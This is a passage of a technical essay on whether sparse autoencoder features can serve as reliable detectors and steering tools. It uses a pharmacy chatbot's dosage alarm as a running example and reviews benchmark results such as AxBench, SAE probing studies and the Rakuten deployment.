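A concept with no latent may still be present in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part is often large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. Of two Gemma Scope SAEs for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, the one with about 38 active latents per token left 23% of the variance unexplained, and the one with about 76 left 19%.

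However, variance explained is a poor guide to whether a reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3 models and varied how many latents could fire. Allowing more to fire barely changed the variance explained, but it usually helped the model predict text better from the reconstructions.

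Measures based on the model's predictions can also make an SAE look better than it is. A common one gives a score of 0 if the model predicts as badly as it does with the whole activation set to zero, and 1 if it predicts as well as it normally does. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activation harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the same SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

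Any average will also hide rare concepts. If a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the variance there, an SAE that misses it completely loses about 0.000005% of the total variance. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE for Qwen3-8B recovered 0.984 of the model's loss after 5 million training tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the first training set and 500 times in the second, but the scores differ by only 0.005.

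An alarm that reads only latents can't detect anything that is solely in the error, and ablation leaves it untouched.

### Latents that fire too often to label

Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to label because the passages that activate them have little obvious in common. Many researchers suspected that these latents were a by-product of training.

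Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are only a by-product of SAE training. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations of a late layer of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. If dense latents were only a by-product, the new SAE should have produced them again, but it had far fewer. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflected something in the model's activations.

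Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the dense latents do, though they explained fewer than half of them. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, others promote next words that begin with a particular letter, and one pair affects how spread out the model's predictions are. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

One group of latents would be especially hard to reuse because their meaning seems to change with the document, so a fixed label would be wrong most of the time. In one text, a pair of opposite latents separated casino facts from a search for a buyer, while in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with 11 such pairs and asked a language model which of the two latents' examples each result resembled. The model judged 2–5% of results unclear when the examples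 came from the same document, and 53–80% when they came from other documents.

Developers can train dense latents away. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent firing, which eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time. If Sun and colleagues are right, the signal those latents captured is still in the model, so the dictionary must either spread it over other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

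Analysts can also create gaps by filtering latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues discarded very rare and very common latents before grouping the rest, although their driving data had been chosen for its unusual situations. The filter suits a search for broad patterns such as left turns, but it might have removed the latents that someone would need if they reused the groups to look for rare hazards.

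### A coverage check for a proposed use

The pharmacy can turn these findings into a check for its alarm. The numbers are suggestions rather than published standards.

1. **Write the list first.** Before looking at the dictionary, the engineer lists what the alarm must cover, such as every medicine in stock, each way of taking it and each language that customers use.
2. **Test each item directly.** Thirty varied examples per item are enough for a first pass. If a latent is silent on all thirty, it probably fires on less than 10% of such cases. An item that activates no relevant latent is a gap, though absorption can also make the expected latent silent.
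3. **Run the dictionary on real chats.** The engineer records which latents fire there but were dead or unlabelled before, and labels the ones that fire on medical messages. Dense latents stay in the record even if nobody can label them.
4. **Look for the concept in the error.** The engineer trains one simple classifier on the full activations, another on the latents and a third on the reconstruction error, then compares them on new examples. If the first and third work but the second doesn't, the model has the information and the dictionary has missed it. A different model needs its own measurement.
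5. **Narrow the claim or fill the gap.** If 340 of 400 medicines pass, the alarm's written claim should name those 340. For the other 60, the pharmacy could try a larger dictionary, train an SAE on medical text or use the classifier on the full activations instead.

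## Testing a feature as a detector

A dosage latent that survives these checks can go into the pharmacy's alarm. Since detection needs no causal evidence, the engineer can test the alarm by comparing its flags with the right answers. The test has five steps:

1. Collect real replies from the chatbot and have a pharmacist mark the ones that state a dose. Use one part of this set to make choices and keep the other part for the final test.
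2. Add near misses, such as "the 200 mg box costs £4", which mentions a quantity but doesn't tell anyone how much to take.
3. Fix the threshold before looking at the final test set.
4. Test separately on text of a new kind, such as replies in another language.
5. Run simpler detectors on the same replies, including a keyword search and a linear probe trained on the labelled replies.

No single source recommends this sequence. The threshold rule follows advice in Mechanistic Validity, and the other steps come from experiments that used them separately.

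The first step requires a separate test set because a large dictionary has so many latents that one can match a few examples by chance. Suppose that none of 65,536 latents was related to doses, and that each fired on a random half of all replies. The chance that a given latent fires on all of 8 replies with a dose and none of 8 replies without one is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. On average, one useless latent would therefore get all 16 right. Real latents fire less often and not independently, but the latent that does best on a few examples will still look better than it is.

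Labelled data can also contain shortcuts. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for latents that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. A keyword search would also have exposed the problem, but only if it had included punctuation.

### One latent against a supervised probe

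*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents detect what their labels describe. It used 500 labels from Neuronpedia for each of four SAEs, two on Gemma-2-2B and two on Gemma-2-9B. For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as negatives. The test set also had near misses that used a related word in a different sense. For a label about river banks, a near miss might mention a savings bank.

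The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. One of them, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, then scores new text by how far its activations point in the resulting direction. Wu and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

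| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| The latent that did best on the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| The latent with the matching label | 0.695 |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who picks a latent by its label. Each concept was the label of a latent, but that latent usually detected the concept poorly. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the average to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a better detector. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the labels, because automated labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

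The high score for word counts suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to classify most examples in this benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's text contains recurring wording that a classifier can learn, and real replies may be harder to classify. AUROC also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are false positives or missed positives. A latent that fires on 40% of positives and never on a negative scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, because AUROC counts each tied pair as half. Such a latent could still be useful, since every example it flags would be a true positive.

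Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, so only about 1% of the texts were positive. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the SAEs still did poorly. Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the reported F1 score, which makes every method look somewhat better than a threshold fixed in advance would.

### Combining latents

A dictionary might still help if a classifier can use many of its latents at once. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard classifiers trained on the activations themselves.

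With this many methods, some SAE probe will win on some task by luck. The researchers therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

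Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better when data were scarce or unreliable, since a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average.

These results conflict with some earlier and parallel work. An Anthropic team had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then made a comparable improvement to the baseline by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways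 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

The same objection applies to Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They added up each latent's values over a whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on the results. On tasks such as detecting toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the classifier achieved F1 scores above 0.8 and outperformed both word counts and a probe on the activations. But the probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement over the probe came from the SAE or the extra tokens.

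### Text of a new kind

A detector that does well on familiar text can fail when the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limit. Across eight tasks with changed test data, SAE probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary logistic regression.

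In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a more detailed test of the same kind, on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by asking only how many words the text contained. For the test on new text, they used other datasets, two unseen jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a prompt in capitals.

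A linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the new text. No single latent could separate even the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on the new text. The team had predicted the opposite because they thought a linear probe would be more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the second gap only to 0.039. The SAE therefore loses some information needed to recognise harmful intent in new forms, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this.

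Smith and colleagues could not say why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn that combination. The misleading patterns in the training data may also have latents of their own, in which case using latents would not make a classifier more likely to rely on the right ones. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority after these and similar results elsewhere, but kept SAEs as a tool.

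### The Rakuten detector

The strongest case for SAE detectors comes from a commercial system. The Japanese technology group Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real customers' data, so the interpretability company Goodfire trained detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones, as it describes in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

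The detectors read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside Rakuten's main model. The SAE version passed the activations through a dictionary of 32,768 latents and then to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Rakuten deployed this version, which lost much less accuracy from synthetic to real messages than a probe on the raw activations and also beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

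Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones: the change from synthetic to real text may have been larger, its dictionary was smaller relative to the model, the task was to classify individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. On English-only data, SAE probes did not outperform ordinary ones. Notes to a podcast with Goodfire staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list detecting personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

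Goodfire reports that its SAE detector found personal data with an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find it. That comparison shows the value of reading a small model's activations, which a probe can also do without an SAE. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding half of an item was enough.

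The deployment is good evidence that a dictionary can help a trained classifier handle new text, but weak evidence that an alarm built on one labelled latent would work. The random forest learned from examples which latents to use, so it could ignore the latents' labels. The pharmacy could copy this design, but it would need labelled examples, which it could also use to train a plain probe.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

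Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that most of the disappointing results come from tasks such as detection and steering, where the SAE has to act on a concept named in advance. They argue that SAEs do better when the goal is to find an unknown concept. To learn what makes people click on a headline, for example, researchers train an SAE on headlines, find the latents that predict clicks and turn those latents' labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas.

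Part of their explanation is that mistakes matter less in discovery. If a latent misses half the headlines about protests, researchers can still notice the theme and check it with a better measure. An alarm that relies on the same latent would miss half the cases. They also point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. I find this reason less convincing, because a classifier trained on few examples can benefit from losing irrelevant information, and that may be what happened at Rakuten.

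The detection studies partly support the distinction. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. However, the team later found that ordinary logistic regression could expose the same errors, so SAEs had a practical advantage here but were not necessary.

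Rakuten's detector is an exception, since everyone knew in advance what counted as a phone number. As a rule of thumb, though, Peng and colleagues' distinction suggests that the pharmacy's engineer could use the dictionary to find unlisted ways of stating a dose, add examples of them to the training data, and use a supervised probe as the alarm.

### Testing whether the label is right

A latent can work well as a detector even if its label is wrong. One latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' study picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". It is more dangerous when a label covers more than the latent detects.

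*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) looks for such cases among supposed reasoning features. Researchers usually find these features by keeping the latents that fire more on text in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also share stock words and phrases. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that a sparse dictionary can favour those stable cues over the reasoning itself, which varies much more from one problem to the next.

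The first test inserts a few words associated with a latent into text that contains no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents fire. For the candidates that depended more on context, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that made them fire, and reworded real reasoning so that they stopped firing.

These counterexamples show that the labels are wrong, but not how often the latents would err on ordinary text. A latent that responds to "therefore" might still find most worked solutions. The pharmacy would need both counterexamples and error rates on ordinary text. The engineer could insert "mg" and "twice daily" into replies about deliveries, and rewrite real doses as "two now and two more at bedtime". If the alarm fires on the altered delivery replies and misses the reworded doses, "drug dosages" is too broad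 a label, and the final test set should include more replies of both kinds.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The random copy of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used is one of several untrained models whose latents get high label scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the random copies had label scores similar to those from the trained models.

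This is possible because even a random network usually gives the same word a similar activation each time. A latent can learn to fire on "mg", and a label describing this pattern will predict its firing well. When the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, words no longer had consistent activations, and the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores missed. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but to only one or a few in the random copies. The paper does not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training, and earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess models had found clear differences between trained and random networks. The baselines for an alarm should include a keyword search, to show whether the latent does more than recognise words.

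Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. One version froze the encoder directions at their random starting values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. Another froze the decoder directions at random values. A third let each decoder direction move, but kept its similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

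The third version came close to a normal SAE on several measures. Its labels predicted whether a latent would fire with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. But this version is less random than it sounds, because the limit on its directions leaves them a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

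The random encoder is the best comparison for a detector, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, but its single best latent still reached an accuracy of 0.65 on tasks like recognising a person's profession or the topic of a news story. The trained SAE reached 0.70, and guessing would give 0.50. With over 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. A latent's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size, as well as with guessing.

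Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. But their tests on artificial data suggest that SAEs are particularly weak at recovering rare concepts. When some of the 3,200 known features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of all the features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

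### How rare cases change the alarm

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. If a share p of replies are real cases, the alarm catches a share H of them, and it wrongly flags a share F of the rest, then

share of flags that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

About 40% of the pharmacy's replies state a dose. Out of 1,000 replies, an alarm with a 95% hit rate would catch 380 of the 400 that state a dose. To keep false flags to 5% of all flags, it could wrongly flag at most 20 of the other 600 replies, a false alarm rate of 3.3%.

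Now suppose that the pharmacy wants to catch replies that recommend a dangerous overdose, and that these make up one reply in 10,000. An alarm with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate sounds good. Out of a million replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 overdoses and wrongly flag 9,999 others:

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless reply in 11,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineer would need to test about 33,000 harmless replies without a false alarm. No false alarms on 3,600 negatives, the number Wu and colleagues added for each concept, would only rule out rates above about 0.08%, and at that rate one flag in ten would be correct.

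The hit rate is also hard to measure, because the pharmacy would have to read about a million replies to find 100 real overdoses. It will probably have to write examples instead, and then it faces the same change from synthetic to real text that Rakuten did.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged reply. A pharmacist could read the flagged replies, about 1% of the total, and might consider that worthwhile to stop 90 overdoses. If the chatbot refused to answer instead, nearly 10,000 customers would lose a harmless reply.

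A second detector could recheck the flags before anyone acts on them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would keep 81 of the 90 overdoses and about 100 of the false alarms, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two detectors built from the same dictionary would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second check should use a different method, such as asking a language model to read the reply.

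## Testing a feature for steering

The pharmacy's alarm can catch a dose only after the chatbot has written it. To stop the chatbot from writing doses, the engineer could steer the model by turning the dosage latent down. The detection tests don't show whether this would work, because they measure only when the latent fires. Even so, people usually choose a feature for steering by reading its label, which assumes that a feature with a good label will also steer the model well. Several teams have tested that assumption since 2025.

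### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench's steering test uses the same Neuronpedia labels and Gemma models as its detection test. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from a public collection of everyday requests and steered the model while it wrote answers of up to 128 tokens. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

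score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring in 2026, print some examples. They steered Gemma-2-9B with an "alcohol" feature and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was

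3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

When steered with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0, while the ordinary average is 1. Golden Gate Claude would often have failed in the same way.

The score also depends on the steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, each a multiple of the latent's highest recorded value. For each concept, they chose the strength that scored best on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also made the concept less recognisable.

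### Prompts and simple baselines did better

The table gives each method's average score over the four layers, next to its average AUROC on the detection test.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
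| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| The latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| The latent that did best on the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Wu and colleagues also compared the methods concept by concept. Counting ties as half a win, the prompt beat the labelled latent 94.5% of the time, and difference in means beat it 58.7% of the time. But the labelled latent beat some supervised methods, including the linear probe.

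The probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept also slightly lowered the steering score. In these models, success at detecting a concept was therefore not evidence of the ability to steer.

The gap between prompts and latents was also wider in the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the labelled latents scored about 0.16 or 0.17 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but prompting should be harder to beat on models that follow instructions better.

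AxBench favours SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from a dictionary's own labels. Someone who starts with their own concept may find no matching latent. However, Wu and colleagues also partly attribute SAEs' low steering scores to the labels. A latent could have a strong, clean effect and still score 0 because its label names something else, and the benchmark can't distinguish this from a latent with no useful effect.

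### Features that track input and features that change output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many latents mainly respond to the model's input, and others mainly change its output. They give each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. They find these tokens by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions, to the decoder direction.

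The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on the list. It is high when the latent fires on the same tokens that its decoder direction promotes.

The output score requires an experiment. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up sharply. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and calculate

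P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. Before the intervention, the highest-ranked token on the list is 2,000th in the vocabulary with a probability of 0.0001, so P is about 0.0001. Afterwards, it ranks first with a probability of 0.8, so P is about 0.8. The output score is therefore also about 0.8.

One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no visible effect on the concept, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher strength it only repeated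 "hair".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write about lenses.

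Removing latents with low output scores raised the number of listed tokens in the steered text, while removing the same number at random did not. This test is partly circular, because it uses the same token list as the output score. AxBench provides a more independent one, and these are its results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
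| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they compare their filtered latents with the scores Wu and colleagues had reported. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the score rose by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, rerunning the benchmark changed the score more than filtering did. Arad and colleagues suggest that their rerun used different instructions or that the language model's ratings are unstable. Either way, small differences between AxBench scores from different papers mean little.

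The filter also changes which concepts are in the average. In the wider sample, a much looser threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the latents, while the LoRA and prompt scores cover all the concepts. Filtering takes little compute and predicts which latents will fail, but it doesn't make any latent steer better. It is therefore more useful to someone who can choose among many latents than to someone who needs one particular concept.

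The output score probably suits some concepts better than others. A latent that makes answers more formal might spread its effect over thousands of words, none of which becomes very likely after "In my experience,". Such a latent would get a low score even if it steered well.

Selecting latents by correlation can lead to much larger errors. Guo and colleagues picked the directions with the largest coefficients in their regressions, which should have had the largest effects on the model's answers. When they steered with these directions, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the actual effect, depending on the model, and the effect went the opposite way in 21% to 50% of cases. Steering typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

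### Whether better-labelled dictionaries steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most direct test of the assumption. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged two scores across 100 latents: how accurately the labels predicted which passages would activate the latents, and the AxBench steering score.

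They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, this statistic asks whether the one with better labels also steers better:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose three SAEs have label scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The first SAE scores lowest on both measures, so the measures agree on the two pairs that include it. They disagree on the second and third SAEs, because the third has better labels but steers worse. With two agreements and one disagreement among three pairs, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Ties require a correction, which is omitted here.

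The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and their tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there are no ties, the better-labelled SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then looked for latents with a strong effect. They turned each latent up after a neutral opening and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

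change = −log p(after) + log p(before)

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is 0.51 − 1.61 = −1.10. Latents with large changes in either direction became candidates. This step does not use the label. For each SAE, the researchers tried several sets of candidates and kept the best. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing by output score gave smaller gains.

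Among the selected latents, the link between labels and steering was no longer clear. The table shows tau before and after selection for some of the groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| SAEs compared | All sampled latents | Latents selected for steering |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.42) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| 18 with the TopK design | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.70) | 0.47 (0.08 to 0.80) |
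| 18 with the Gated design | −0.20 (−0.55 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.37 to 0.39) |
| 15 with about 50 active latents | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.87) | 0.25 (−0.18 to 0.63) |
| 15 with about 520 active latents | −0.22 (−0.59 to 0.16) | −0.18 (−0.65 to 0.35) |
| 30 on Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.44) |
| 30 on Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 (−0.06 to 0.48) | −0.05 (−0.31 to 0.21) |

Each group has only 15 to 30 SAEs, so the intervals are too wide to rank the groups confidently. The link clearly held after selection only in the TopK group. But if none of the 14 groups had a real link, at least one would still show a result this strong about 10% of the time.

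Part of the overall link may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, tau averaged only 0.17, and its interval included zero. If sparser SAEs tend to have both better labels and better steering, a user who has already chosen a sparsity level learns less from the label scores than 0.30 suggests.

The evidence that the link disappears is weaker than the evidence that it was modest to begin with. The two overall intervals overlap, and the researchers don't report a test of the difference. Some of the selected sets contained only a few latents, so their average scores were noisy, and noise pushes tau towards zero. Keeping the best of several sets also makes the gains from selection look larger than a user should expect on new concepts.

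An earlier version of the study reported a tau of −0.07 for its second analysis, which compared label scores with each SAE's percentage improvement after selection. The final version compares label scores with the steering score itself and reports different subgroup intervals.

A simpler experiment in the final version is more directly relevant to choosing a feature by its label. The researchers steered with only the 10% of latents whose labels scored best. Compared with using all the sampled latents, the steering score fell by about 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. One latent for the symbol "pi" had a perfect label score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0.

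The study's examples of the opposite case are less convincing. One latent, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had a label score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any fluent paragraph contains such words, so the model's output could get a high concept rating without steering. The label score is also worse than it looks. Ten of the 14 test passages were random, and if the latent was inactive on those ten, a judge who always predicted inactivity would score 10/14, or 0.71. Vague labels can therefore lower the label score and raise the steering score, which would make the link between the two look weaker than it is.

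### Features labelled from human tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen challenged AxBench's conclusion about SAEs by changing where the labels came from. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions and tag them with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run each post through Gemma-2-9B and record the share of its tokens on which each latent fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, the latent counts as predicting the tag.
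2. Compare these predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is.
3. Discard tags that appear fewer than 50 times and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They then steered with each remaining latent, using 20 instructions and 20 strengths. They chose the strength using some of the instructions, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

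On several forums, the features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but still worse than prompts. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the original poor ones, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test.

They had tuned the procedure's settings on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so to check for overfitting, they also tested it on layer 17 and on the other four forums. It worked there too. It did not work on Llama-3.1-8B, where they used a different collection of SAEs and could not steer well.

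The most surprising result is that steering became only modestly worse without the output score, the one part of the procedure that measures an effect. Most of the latents that best matched human tags could therefore also steer the model, even though nobody had selected them for that. This is the best evidence so far that reading a feature well can help someone control a model with it.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the weak correlation across the 90 SAEs. That study compared average label scores across whole dictionaries, while Jørgensen and Hansen took the top 50 matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. A measure that is weak on average can still be useful for the top matches. Their measure is also more demanding, because a latent must fire on most posts about a topic and on few others. And their labels are topics that people chose for themselves, which are easier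 to recognise in an answer than "terms related to asymptotic theory, robustness, and statistical estimation methods", a label from the 90-SAE study.

### How far the rebuttal answers AxBench

AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well its latent steers, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and use their procedure to select which concepts to test. Their results show that some labelled features steer well, while AxBench's results concern a typical feature with an automated label, so both findings can hold for the same dictionary.

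Suppose the pharmacy wants to control 20 things about its chatbot, and the procedure finds good features for six of them, with an average score of 0.6. If the other 14 have no usable feature and score 0, the average across all 20 is 0.18. That is close to AxBench's original result for SAEs, even though the features the procedure found are all good.

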